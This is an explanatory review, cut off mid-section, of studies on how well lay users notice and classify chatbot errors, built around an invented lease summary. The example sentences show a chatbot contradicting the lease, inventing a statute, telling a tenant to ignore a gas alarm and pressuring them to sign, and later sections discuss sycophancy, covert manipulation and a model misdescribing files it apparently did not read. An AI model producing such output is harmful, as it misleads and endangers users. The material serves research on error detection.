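# How well lay users diagnose what went wrong in AI outputs

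## What diagnosing an AI error involves and how it is measured

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on large language models, programs that generate text by predicting what is likely to come next. The text is fluent whether or not it is correct. Most readers are lay users, meaning they have no training in evaluating AI systems or none in the subject of the answer. Many chatbots have a thumbs-down button or a report form, and what developers learn from this feedback depends on how well the user understood the problem.

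Diagnosis means noticing that an output is faulty and correctly naming the kind of fault. To turn a diagnosis into a useful report, the user must also decide that reporting is worth the trouble and then pick one of the form's ready-made reasons, known as presets. The order can vary, because someone with only a vague sense that something is wrong with an answer may open the form and find a name for the problem among the presets.

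Some errors are lost at each step between a faulty answer and an accurate report. In a hypothetical example, users might notice 60 out of 100 faulty answers, name the fault correctly in 30, report 3 of those, and choose the same category as an expert for 2. The developer receives three reports and cannot tell from them where the other 97 cases dropped out. The reports also don't show which faults are common. Invented citations and facts dominate students' accounts in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), which attributes this to how easily students can check them rather than how often they occur.

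### One lease, four faults

Suppose a tenant gives a chatbot a draft lease and asks for a summary. The lease sets a notice period of two months. It also carries a warning: if the gas alarm sounds, leave the flat and call the emergency line. Most of the summary is fine, but it includes these sentences:

- "You can leave with one month's notice."
- "The Tenants' Early Exit Act lets you cancel within 30 days." (There is no such act.)
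- "You can ignore the warning about the gas alarm."
- "Clever tenants sign today."

"Hallucination" is the general term for output that is false or unsupported, and it covers both the notice period and the act. The notice period is a source contradiction, which means it conflicts with something the system received, such as a document, a search result or an earlier message. The tenant can confirm this by reading the lease. The act is a fabrication, which means the system made it up. The lease doesn't mention the act, but that doesn't show whether the act exists, so the tenant has to check elsewhere. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) makes the same practical distinction. A summary that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome contradicts its source, while a reader needs outside knowledge to check one that adds a rainforest to Paris.

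Whether a sentence is a hallucination can depend on what the reader checks it against. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) imagine a model that receives a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and answers that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. The answer contradicts the passage but is true of the world. They propose first stating the reference and a rule for which source takes precedence when sources conflict, then counting an output as a hallucination if at least one claim visible to the user is false by that standard. Similarly, in the lease example, if the law capped notice periods at one month, "one month" would misreport the document but describe the tenant's rights correctly.

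The gas sentence is harmful content, meaning output that could injure, demean or endanger someone, whether or not it is true. In *AILuminate* (2025), the industry consortium MLCommons sets out a hazard standard under which calling a dangerous activity or object categorically safe can be a violation. For medical, legal, financial and electoral advice, annotators check whether the response includes a disclaimer and disregard whether the advice is accurate. A correct sentence about the tenant's legal rights therefore fails if the response doesn't warn the tenant to verify it. *Large Language Models as Information Sources* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also lists dangerous advice separately from misinformation, drawing on focus groups with public health professionals and people who had looked for health information. One professional gave the example of advising someone with an abusive partner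 to set clear boundaries, which sounds sensible but can provoke more violence.

"Clever tenants sign today" is manipulation, which means steering a person's choice by means other than relevant reasons. It flatters and hurries the tenant without giving any information about the lease. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, contrast manipulation with rational persuasion, which offers facts and reasons that the person can weigh. "The rent goes up on Monday for anyone who has not signed" would be persuasion if true, but both fabrication and manipulation if the system made it up. Akbulut and colleagues also separate harm in the process from harm in the outcome, so "Clever tenants sign today" is manipulative even if the tenant ignores it and waits a week. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) stresses that manipulation is often covert,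 which makes it harder for the tenant to notice.

A dark pattern is a recurring design or conversational tactic that steers users against their own interests. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) covers five that occur in conversation: sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery), brand bias, implied human feelings or experience, "sneaking" (changing content beyond what the user asked for, without making it obvious) and harmful generation. Harmful generation need not be manipulative, so its inclusion shows how loosely the category is defined. Expert lists of failures differ on many such points.

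One sentence can also fit two kinds of error on any list. The advice to ignore the gas warning contradicts the lease and endangers the tenant, so a user who ticked either "inaccurate" or "harmful" would be right. *AILuminate* avoids this problem because its annotators only decide whether a response is unacceptable under some category, but the problem remains for a form that accepts only one tick. Some faults fit none of the four kinds neatly. If the summary had left out the gas warning, for example, every sentence in it could have been true. Zhou and colleagues treat the omission of critical details as a separate category.

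### What a flag is worth

The detection rate is the share of faulty outputs that users mark as faulty. It means little alone, since a user who flags everything scores 100%. Its companion is the false alarm rate, the share of sound outputs that users mark as faulty. Signal detection theory, a framework for studying judgement under uncertainty, uses the two rates to separate a person's ability to tell faulty from sound from their readiness to call something faulty, which *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025) terms bias. Someone who grows more suspicious without growing more discerning pushes both rates up. (Anyone reading further should know that misinformation research often treats the true item as the signal. In *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, a "false alarm" is a falsehood that somebody believed.)

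Neither rate gives the chance that a flagged answer is really false. For that one also needs the base rate, the share of all answers that are false. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that users flag 60% of false answers and 30% of true ones, and that 10% of answers are false. Out of 1,000 answers:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| True answers | 270 | 630 | 900 |
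| Total | 330 | 670 | 1,000 |

Of the 330 answers users flag, only 60 (18%) are false. Users flag false answers at twice the rate of true ones, but most of their flags are mistaken because there are nine times as many true answers as false ones.

If half of the answers are false, the same users, no more skilled than before, flag 300 false answers and 150 true ones, so 67% of their flags are correct. Medical tests show the same effect. *How to Ease the Pain*, a guide to bringing diagnostic tests to market, gives the example of a test that detects 90% of ill people and clears 80% of healthy ones. A positive result is correct 82% of the time when half the population is ill, but only 19% of the time when 5% is.

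If a study puts errors in half its materials to have enough to analyse, a user's flag will look far more trustworthy than it would in ordinary use, where errors are rarer. The detection and false alarm rates should carry over to ordinary use better, though even that is an assumption. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* treats the corresponding properties of a medical test as stable for practical purposes, but concedes that study design and population can shift them. People's rates are probably less stable than those of tests, because a participant who expects errors may read more carefully than an everyday user who does not.

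### Scoring the category

Category accuracy is the share of user reports whose category matches the one experts assign. It covers only the faults that users reported, so it can be high even when users miss most faults. It is also inflated when one category is much more common than the others. If experts file 70% of reports under "inaccurate", a user who always chooses "inaccurate" reaches 70% without reading the outputs.

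Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that two judges would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In another invented example, a user and an expert each label the same 100 faulty answers and agree on 70, so their observed agreement is 0.70. The user chooses "inaccurate" 50 times, "harmful" 30 times and "manipulative" 20 times; the expert's counts are 60, 20 and 20. If both had assigned their labels at random in these proportions, they would have agreed on "inaccurate" with probability 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.30, on "harmful" with 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06 and on "manipulative" with 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04. Chance agreement is therefore 0.40, and kappa is (0.70 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.50, which means the pair achieved half of the possible agreement beyond chance. A user who always chooses "inaccurate" gets a kappa of 0.

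Correcting for chance agreement matters most when faults are rare. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025) point out in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* that raw agreement then mostly reflects the cases both judges passed as normal. For example, two judges who each flag a random 5% of answers will agree on about 90% of all answers.

Kappa also has a limitation that affects the gas sentence. Its standard versions require mutually exclusive categories, as Moons and Vandervieren (2025) explain in *Measuring agreement among several raters*. If the user ticks "harmful" and the expert ticks "inaccurate", the formula records a disagreement, although both are right. The paper's alternative lets each judge tick several boxes, treats every category as a separate yes-or-no question, and pools the results.

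### When the experts disagree

All of these scores treat the expert's label as correct. If the expert picks the right category only 80% of the time, a user who is never wrong will match the expert in only 80% of cases, and the other 20% will count as the user's mistakes.

Such disagreement is common, even about whether a fault is present. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025) had three trained annotators independently judge 200 real chatbot conversations for hallucinations. Their agreement was 0.591 on Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two judges. A lead annotator settled the disputed cases, so anyone scored against those labels is partly scored against one person's decisions.

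How tightly does this limit the measurement of lay users? *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) takes a hard line. In its astronomy pilot human raters agreed with one another at a kappa of only 0.17, and it concludes that labels this inconsistent give nothing against which to check any judge, whether a person or an AI model. Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, gives a reason to soften that a little. He treats each rater's score as a true score plus random error. The reliability of the raters' average is the share of its variation that comes from true differences between essays, and the best agreement that a perfect scorer could reach is roughly the square root of that reliability. This ceiling lies above the agreement between two individual raters, because averaging cancels some of the error. In a simulation with noisy raters,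 a scorer who knew every true score reached 0.89 against the average of two raters, who managed only 0.68 with each other. (Both figures are for a kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones.)

So a lay user could in principle agree with a panel of experts better than the experts agree among themselves. But Uto's result assumes that rating errors are random and that a true score exists, and both assumptions may be false for some faults. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 AI responses on mental health. Reliability was poor (0.087 to 0.295 on a scale where 1 is perfect), which they attributed to different clinical philosophies. Averaging ratings from more psychiatrists would not remove those differences. When experts disagree in this way, a low score for lay users is weak evidence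 that they diagnose errors poorly.

### Symptom and cause

The wrong notice period the tenant sees is a symptom that could have several causes. Many systems handle long documents with a retrieval step, which fetches passages that seem relevant and passes them to the model. This step may have fetched the wrong clause, or none. The model may have received the right clause but misinterpreted it, or its training may have rewarded confident answers over admissions of doubt. All of these causes produce the same words on the screen, "one month's notice".

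Expert vocabulary does not always keep the two apart. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) objects that the common split between faithfulness (to the input) and factuality (about the world) confuses where an error came from with the test that exposed it. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) define one of their two types of hallucination as output inconsistent with the model's training data. Under their definition, a model trained up to September 2023 that names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics host after the Paris games is out of date but has not hallucinated. Users see the wrong city but not the training data, so they cannot apply this definition.

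Manipulation raises the same difficulty. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) describes it along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. The tenant can see that a sentence is pushy, but can't tell from the sentence alone whether anyone tuned the chatbot to get leases signed, which is a question about incentives and intent.

The cause of an AI error is sometimes visible. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) describes how Google's AI Overview presented an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers as fact and cited the story. Anyone who followed the citation could see what had gone wrong. More often, Shao argues, the layers of data, training and prompting make the origin of an error hard to isolate, even for researchers. A tenant who reports that "it didn't read my file" is guessing at the cause, but the tenant can see that the summary gives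 one month and the lease gives two. Reporting that discrepancy gives an engineer with access to the system's logs a place to start.

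## Noticing that an answer is false

The tenant has no document to compare with the sentence about the Tenants' Early Exit Act, so they must rely on general knowledge and how plausible it sounds, or decide it is worth looking up. Researchers usually study this by showing people isolated questions and answers, some of them false, and asking how accurate each answer is.

### Subtle and obvious falsehoods

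Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, tested 419 adults in the United States. They had GPT-3.5 (the September 2023 version) write three answers to each of 54 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. One answer was true. For the "minor hallucination", they told the model to change small details and stay believable, and for the "major hallucination", to add substantial, noticeable fabrications.

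One question was how Napoleon's height compared with other men's at the time. The true answer puts him at about 5 feet 6.5 inches, slightly below average. The minor version makes him 5 feet 4 and "notably shorter", and the major version makes him 7 feet 2. The minor version repeats a popular myth, so participants who believed the myth may have found that version more convincing than the true answer.

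Each participant rated 18 answers, six of each kind, from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). About half of them saw a warning with every answer that it might contain inaccurate information about people, places or facts. Nahar and colleagues published the shares of correct and unsure judgements, and the share of wrong judgements is the remainder:

| Answer | Warning | Mean rating | Judged inaccurate | Unsure | Judged accurate |
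|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | No | 3.97 | 9% | 19% | 72% |
| True | Yes | 4.00 | 8% | 20% | 72% |
| Minor hallucination | No | 3.27 | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Minor hallucination | Yes | 3.13 | 32% | 22% | 46% |
| Major hallucination | No | 2.56 | 48% | 24% | 27% |
| Major hallucination | Yes | 2.30 | 57% | 20% | 23% |

Without a warning, participants caught a quarter of the subtle falsehoods. For each one they caught, they believed two and were unsure about another.

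The mean ratings alone would make lay users look better at noticing false answers. True answers were rated highest, followed by those with minor errors and then those with major errors, and the differences are far too large to be due to chance. But a mean accuracy rating doesn't measure how many people noticed that an answer was false. Someone who rates a false answer 4 instead of 5 lowers the mean without having noticed the error. A mean of 3 could come from a group in which everybody is unsure, or from one in which half are certain the answer is true and half are certain it is false.

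A detection rate calculated from ratings depends on the cut-off the researcher chooses. If "unsure" counted as a flag, the detection rate for minor hallucinations would double to 50%, but the false alarm rate would triple, from 9% to 28%.

Nahar and colleagues describe detection without a warning as at or below chance, which seems too harsh. Participants answered on a five-point scale with a midpoint, so the 50% chance level for a choice between "true" and "false" doesn't apply. It is better to compare detection with the false alarm rate, which is how often participants rejected true answers. They rejected minor hallucinations almost three times as often as true answers, and major ones more than five times as often, so they could tell hallucinations from true answers to some degree.

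That ability has limited value in ordinary use, though. In the experiment, two-thirds of the answers were false. If one answer in ten contained a subtle falsehood and people judged as these participants did, only about a quarter of the answers they flagged would be false.

Afterwards, participants chose from a list their reasons for judging answers false. The most common was that the claims were unverifiable (71%), followed by logical errors and a lack of common sense (58% each). An unverifiable claim may still be true, and a false claim, such as that Napoleon was 5 feet 4, need not contain a logical error.

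### Does a general warning help?

In this experiment, the warning helped a little, raising detection of minor hallucinations by about 6 percentage points and of major ones by 9. It did not change belief in true answers, so participants became better at telling true answers from false ones, not just more suspicious.

The warning also increased the share of minor hallucinations that participants marked with a dislike button from 25% to 30%, and of major ones from 44% to 52%, while dislikes of true answers stayed at 10%. Likes did not change significantly, and participants who saw the warning still liked 49% of the minor hallucinations. A developer who used these buttons as feedback would therefore receive many likes for false answers.

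Other evidence on warnings is less encouraging. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed studies of people using AI for tasks and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures tested. In one study, medical students worked on diagnoses with ChatGPT, and the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" made no difference to how they took its advice. In another, a countermeasure made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of the false claims they read.

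The results may conflict because the studies measured different things. Blanchard and colleagues separate scepticism (recognising that an answer may need checking), verification (checking it) and reliance (letting it affect a decision). A person can doubt an answer and still use it. Nahar and colleagues asked participants to judge accuracy 18 times in a row, whereas the medical students had to make a diagnosis. The warning in the rating experiment was also accurate for two answers in three. The permanent notice under a chatbot's text box is accurate much less often, so users have good reason to stop reading it.

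People don't seem to like such notices much either. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 US adults in May 2025 and had them highlight the wording they found helpful or unhelpful in sample notices. Respondents favoured reminders to check the results over statements that AI makes mistakes, and some wanted to know how to check. Blanchard and colleagues see more promise in telling users where a system tends to fail. In one study they reviewed, such descriptions helped people verify errors in three kinds of task.

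### Adding a web search

A follow-up, *Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025), let some participants check answers against search results. It again used 54 questions from TruthfulQA, but the answers came from GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1, all queried in August 2024. Each of 560 participants rated nine answers, three of each kind. One group saw only the answers. Another also saw screenshots of the top three Google results for each question. The third had to run a search themselves, starting from a prefilled query they could edit, and upload a screenshot of what they found.

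| Mean accuracy rating (1 to 5) | True | Minor hallucination | Major hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search results | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
| Results supplied | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
| Own search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |

Participants believed false answers less after searching for themselves or seeing supplied search results. Neither kind of search lowered belief in true answers, and only participants' own searches raised it. The quality of the results doesn't explain this difference, since about 91% contained a correct answer in both groups. The paper suggests that people may discount evidence when a system supplies it in support of its own answer, but the study did not test this.

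Even when participants had search results, their average rating for minor hallucinations was still on the "accurate" side of the midpoint. The right answer was nearly always among the results, so participants must often have overlooked it or failed to see that it conflicted with the answer they were rating. The published results are mean ratings, not detection rates, so how often this happened is unclear.

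Participants who ran their own searches were also more confident in their judgements, most clearly about true answers (4.32 out of 5, against 3.91 without search results). But confidence was a poor indicator of skill. People who said they enjoy demanding thinking were more confident throughout, but they did better than others only on the major hallucinations.

Search results helped participants notice errors but also lowered their ratings of the AI system, to about 3.3 out of 5, compared with 3.55 in the group without them.

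### Health answers: laypeople, experts and models

Most people have less chance of knowing the answer to a medical question than to a general-knowledge one. *MEDHALU*, by Agarwal, Jin and colleagues, compared 30 laypeople with 30 people who had at least an undergraduate degree in medicine or health, all native English speakers in the UK. The researchers took questions from three existing collections and instructed GPT-3.5 to write the false answers. Each person judged 50 answers in two hours, and three laypeople and three experts judged each answer. The researchers also gave three models the same task.

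The table gives accuracy and then macro-F1. F1 combines the share of a judge's flags that are correct with the share of cases the judge catches. Macro-F1 averages the F1 for false answers and the F1 for sound ones.

| | HealthQA | LiveQA | MedicationQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | 67%, 0.65 | 51%, 0.47 | 58%, 0.57 |
| Experts | 81%, 0.79 | 59%, 0.57 | 73%, 0.71 |
| GPT-4 | 57%, 0.57 | 57%, 0.52 | 55%, 0.55 |
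| GPT-3.5 | 57%, 0.56 | 57%, 0.52 | 56%, 0.55 |
| Llama 2 | 62%, 0.52 | 56%, 0.50 | 57%, 0.50 |

The accuracy figures can mislead because about three-quarters of the answers in the full dataset are false. Someone who called every answer false would be right 71% to 75% of the time, more often than the laypeople on all three collections and the experts on two. That strategy would score a macro-F1 of only about 0.43, so macro-F1 is the fairer measure.

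Laypeople did reasonably well on HealthQA, which has short questions written by medical experts. If the sampled answers had the same proportion of false answers as the full dataset, the published scores imply that laypeople caught roughly 60% of the false answers and experts caught nearly 80%, and that both groups rejected about one in ten correct answers.

LiveQA's questions are closer to what people type into a chatbot. They come from members of the public and average 42 words. In one, an airport worker with shingles asks when it is safe to go back to work. On these questions, laypeople did about as well as chance, and experts did not do much better.

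It is hard to say how much of the gap comes from medical knowledge. The experts told the researchers they had spotted the errors by using what they knew and by looking things up on sites such as UpToDate and the NHS website, and a layperson could do some of that too.

The labels may also be unreliable. One sample answer to a question about what hydrogen peroxide ear drops do to a broken eardrum reads, in full, "Be very careful. Hydrogen peroxide can damage you." Agarwal and colleagues count this as a hallucination because it doesn't answer the question, but a layperson could reasonably see nothing false in it. They also report a kappa of 0.83 between the experts and the intended labels, which is hard to reconcile with the experts being right only 59% of the time on LiveQA.

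The models did no better than laypeople except on LiveQA. All three models date from 2023 or earlier, so this result is weak evidence about whether a current model could help a user check a health answer.

### What a missed error leaves behind

Someone who misses an error might still faintly sense that something is off. Zhu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents*, looked for signs of this in the brain. They recorded EEG, the electrical activity at the scalp, from 27 people aged 19 to 30. Each participant looked at a picture for six seconds, then read a sentence about it one word at a time and decided whether it matched. The sentences came from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model that describes images. Half contained an error the model had made on its own, such as a wrong object, number or action.

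Participants judged 84% of the sentences correctly. When they recognised an error, their brain response to the false word was stronger than to a correct word, starting within about a tenth of a second and continuing past half a second. When they missed the error, their response did not differ significantly from their response to a correct word.

They then trained classifiers to distinguish the two kinds of word using only the EEG. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best classifier reached 0.94 for errors the participant had recognised, when trained and tested on the same person. For missed errors it reached only 0.53.

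This fits the idea that a missed error reads like correct text, but doesn't prove it, because participants missed few errors and the study could reliably detect only medium or large effects. One part of the response, around 400 milliseconds after the word, also did not differ significantly between recognised and missed errors, and Zhu and colleagues suggest that people may register some conflict without being aware of it. The task was also easier than judging a chatbot's claim about the law, because participants had just seen the picture and knew they were looking for mismatches.

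Even conscious suspicion may not change much. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), participants worked with AI responses that contained a planted fault, and could go along with the faulty paragraph or ask for changes. For some of them the assistant asked clarifying questions before it answered. Participants reported noticing the specific fault in 50% of the faulty responses without clarifying questions and in 40% with them, a difference that could be chance. Adding the cases in which they only suspected that something was wrong brings the figures to 73% and 63%. But the suspicion had almost no effect on what they did:

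| What the participant reported | Went along with the faulty paragraph |
|---|---|
| Noticed the fault | 24% |
| Only suspected something | 90% |
| Noticed nothing | 92% |

When participants said they had noticed the fault in a response, they named it in their request 72% of the time, compared with at most 4% of the time otherwise. A developer reading those requests would hardly ever learn of a fault that the user had only suspected.

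When the assistant had asked clarifying questions, participants were less likely to name a fault related to one of those questions (23%) than an unrelated one (37%). Perhaps people assume that an assistant will get a point right after asking about it.

### Why people cannot count the errors they missed

Most people know that chatbots make mistakes. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) surveyed 192 people, mainly in Germany and Switzerland, around the turn of 2025. Of those who used such systems, 82% knew of hallucinations. 68% said they had encountered one, 18% said they had not, and 14% were unsure. In the US survey by Kelley and colleagues, 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes.

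These figures measure awareness, and they are compatible with poor detection. Suppose a user remembers ten false answers from the past year. The system may have given 12 and the user caught nearly all of them, or it may have given 100 and the user caught one in ten. So a user's report of having met a hallucination is decent evidence, but a user who reports none could have a reliable system or could be reading inattentively. One of Ryser's respondents acknowledged this uncertainty: "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected".

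Researchers avoid this problem in experiments by planting the errors themselves, so they know how many there are, whereas a user at home does not.

The signs people rely on make the problem worse. Of the respondents who had encountered a hallucination, 58% said poor content quality gave it away, describing answers as inconsistent or simply wrong, for example. This sign can expose a claim that Napoleon was 7 feet tall, but not an invented act with a sensible name and a 30-day deadline. Users who judge by quality will therefore remember the obvious errors and conclude that errors are easy to spot.

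Checking could correct this impression, but people choose what to check. Of the 890 people who gave Kelley and colleagues a usable answer about checking, 75% said they checked at least sometimes. Some (11%) said they checked when a result looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew, so they would not check a convincing error. One respondent didn't check results on subjects they felt they knew well enough.

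*The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that when a chatbot's answer was wrong, participants who felt more familiar with the topic were less likely to end up with the right answer, as were those who trusted chatbots more.

### What a questionnaire can measure

Developers may still want to know how reliable a system seems to its users. Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026), in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, offer a ten-item questionnaire for this purpose. It covers factual accuracy, whether the user could verify sources, logical coherence, how deceptively the system presented errors, and whether it responded to correction. Each topic has one positive and one negative statement, which the user rates from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). The score for a topic is

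score = (rating of positive statement − rating of negative statement) / 4

It runs from −1 to +1, and the overall score is the average of the five topics.

Suppose the tenant believes the Tenants' Early Exit Act is real and is happy with the summary. The tenant strongly agrees that the response was factually reliable (+2) and strongly disagrees that the system often made things up (−2). The factual accuracy score is then (2 + 2) / 4 = 1, the highest possible. A neighbour who knows tenancy law would give the same summary a much lower score.

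Müller and colleagues acknowledge that "a user who cannot detect an error cannot report it". They tried the questionnaire on 193 people without professional AI experience, who used the free or public versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and DeepSeek in October and November 2025. Participants asked about things they knew or could easily check. They also asked trick questions, such as a request to describe the career of an invented chemist. Both kinds of question made errors easier to notice than usual.

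The answers were coherent, and people took about four minutes to complete the form. Users rated factual accuracy at 0.34 but non-deceptive presentation at 0.09. In 44% of evaluations, they agreed that the system had presented false information confidently and misleadingly, while in 23% they agreed that it had frequently produced false information. This suggests that the difficulty of recognising errors bothered users more than the number of errors. However, users could report only the errors they eventually recognised.

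A questionnaire like this can show whether users find one version of a product more trustworthy than another and which aspect bothers them, but not which version makes fewer errors. Nobody has yet compared its scores with an independent count of errors. Müller and colleagues propose doing so with at least 200 conversations, and say the scale should be renamed or restructured if its correlation with factual precision is below 0.20.

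### Rarer and subtler errors

Most of the false answers in these experiments came from models now several generations old. People may be better or worse at noticing the errors of current models.

Subtler errors are harder to notice, as both experiments by Nahar and colleagues found. Comparing the two experiments also hints that newer models may write more convincing falsehoods. Without any aid, participants rated GPT-3.5's minor hallucinations 0.70 points below its true answers. For the 2024 models, that gap was only 0.32 points, and the gap for major hallucinations shrank from 1.41 to 0.97. But the researchers had also changed their instructions to the models, so the newer models may not be the reason for the smaller gaps.

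Recent studies don't show how often people notice the mistakes that a leading model makes by itself, without anything to compare the output with. In *Who Thinks First?*, Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026) used the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro as a writing assistant and then had 398 people evaluate AI-written passages. But they planted errors in half of the passages, and participants could consult summaries of the sources. The errors in the EEG study arose naturally, but they came from a small model, and the researchers picked out clear cases.

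The effect of rarity is even less certain, because none of these experiments varied how common errors were, and in all of them at least half of the answers were false. People may well become less watchful as errors become rarer. In the survey by Kelley and colleagues, some respondents said they had checked results at first but stopped once they trusted the system, and the researchers expect that the inclination to check may change as mistakes become fewer or more subtle.

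Users could catch a smaller share of false answers and still be misled less often, if the model gave fewer of them. In the first experiment, people without a warning caught 25% of minor hallucinations. At that rate, if 100 out of 1,000 answers were false, users would miss 75. If a better model gave only 20 false answers per 1,000, and users became so careless that they caught just 10% of them, they would miss 18.

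The same improvement makes users' flags less useful to the developer who reads them. Even if users stay as alert as before, they will now flag 5 false answers and about 84 true ones, so only 6% of the flags will point to a real error, down from about 25%.

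## Telling invention from contradiction of a source

Once the tenant knows that something in the summary is wrong, they have to work out what. The one-month notice period contradicts the lease and the Tenants' Early Exit Act is invented, but the tenant can't tell this from the wording, so they have to check both.

### What each check involves

To show that the act is fabricated, the tenant has to establish that it doesn't exist. A failed search is weak evidence of that, because the tenant may have used the wrong name or searched the wrong country's laws. A housing lawyer knows where to find the complete list of statutes and can stop searching once the act isn't on it, whereas a layperson rarely knows when to stop.

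To check the notice period, the tenant has to find the right clause in the lease and compare it with the summary on the length of notice (one month or two), who it applies to (tenant or landlord), and when it starts (the date of the letter or the end of the month). This can settle the question, unless the tenant overlooks a later clause that changes the earlier one.

Some claims are neither stated nor denied in the source, and these may still be true. In *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* (2024), two medical experts compared summaries for patients with one part of the hospital record. They marked 286 hallucinations in 100 summaries by doctors and 114 in 100 by language models. In both sets, the most common label was for wording that the record didn't support. The doctors had presumably drawn on other knowledge, but someone with only that part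 of the record could not tell whether an unsupported claim came from such knowledge or was invented by a model.

### A real page that says something else

An answer with a citation can require both checks. Suppose the tenant asks how long a landlord may hold on to a deposit. The chatbot answers "60 days" and links to a housing charity's page. The page exists, but it gives a limit of 14 days. To diagnose the fault, the tenant has to work through several questions:

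1. Does the page exist? If not, the citation is probably a fabrication, although the charity may have moved the page.
2. Does the page mention a time limit for deposits? If not, it doesn't support the claim, which may still be true.
3. Does it give the same limit? If not, the answer contradicts its source.

A tenant who gets to the last question has all the evidence for a source contradiction but may still report that the chatbot "made up the 60 days". That is a fair description in everyday English, since the number isn't on the page. "Made up" describes where the user thinks the claim came from, while the expert term describes what it conflicts with. A form whose only preset is "inaccurate" wouldn't record the difference anyway.

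The difference matters to whoever has to fix the problem. Software can easily test whether a link opens, but checking whether the page supports the claim requires reading it. An engineer who gets a complaint about a "made-up source" might open the link, see a real page and close the report.

Experts also use the words loosely. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) describes a research session with the model Fable 5. The model's tables of results were accurate, but it misdescribed what an existing script did and wrongly treated the paper as lacking a particular test instrument. The author caught the errors by questioning inconsistencies in the model's account. The appendix lists them as "fabricated claims", and the model's own output also called them "fabrications".

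If the model had read the script and the paper, these errors contradicted its sources. If it never opened them, it invented a description of a real file, and "fabrication" is a reasonable word for that. The same distinction applies to the deposit page, which the chatbot may have misread or linked without reading.

### How common each kind is in real conversations

Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher's benchmark, AuthenHallu, gives some idea of the mix. It contains 400 English conversations that people had with 25 models between April and August 2023. Each conversation has two questions and two answers, so there are 800 pairs. Ren and colleagues found hallucinations in 251 of them (31.4%) and sorted these into three types:

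| Type | What the answer conflicts with | Example | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-conflicting | Established knowledge about the world | An answer gets the energy of a falling object wrong | 157 (62.5%) |
| Input-conflicting | What the user wrote | Asked how to make amphetamines, the model describes what they are | 85 (33.9%) |
| Context-conflicting | The model's own text | The steps of a calculation don't agree with each other | 9 (3.6%) |

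These types don't match the distinction between fabrication and source contradiction. An invented law would count as fact-conflicting, but so does the physics mistake, which involves no invention. The amphetamine answer addresses a different question from the one the user asked but doesn't contradict any document, and some users would take it for a polite refusal.

The benchmark is also weak evidence of how often chatbots misreport documents. To keep the work manageable, the researchers dropped conversations with questions longer than 156 words, which would exclude almost everyone who had pasted in a document as long as a lease. Almost half of the remaining conversations were with one small model, Vicuna-13b, so the 31.4% figure doesn't describe current systems either.

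Ren and colleagues give a kappa only for whether an answer contained a hallucination, so it is unknown how well the annotators agreed on type. One annotator labelled the second half of the conversations alone. Two trained people might therefore sort the 251 hallucinations quite differently.

Ren and colleagues also asked six open-weight models to sort the hallucinations by type. The best, Gemma-3-27B, reached an F1 of 0.70, weighted by how common each type is. Labeling every hallucination fact-conflicting would have scored about 0.48, and two of the six models did worse. Newer models may well do better, but these would have been poor guides for a user unsure how to classify an error.

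### Do users open the source?

A link helps with diagnosis only if the user follows it. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 US adults eight yes-or-no questions each, along with answers from a fictional chatbot. They chose questions that most people in a pilot had got wrong, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three links, both or neither.

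The linked pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate. A wrong answer with links therefore usually did not match the real page it linked to, as in the deposit example.

| Participants who agreed with Theta | Neither | Explanation only | Links only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When Theta was right | 67% | 78% | 73% | 80% |
| When Theta was wrong | 78% | 83% | 68% | 77% |

Links on their own helped in both directions, raising agreement with right answers and lowering it with wrong ones. Explanations raised agreement with both.

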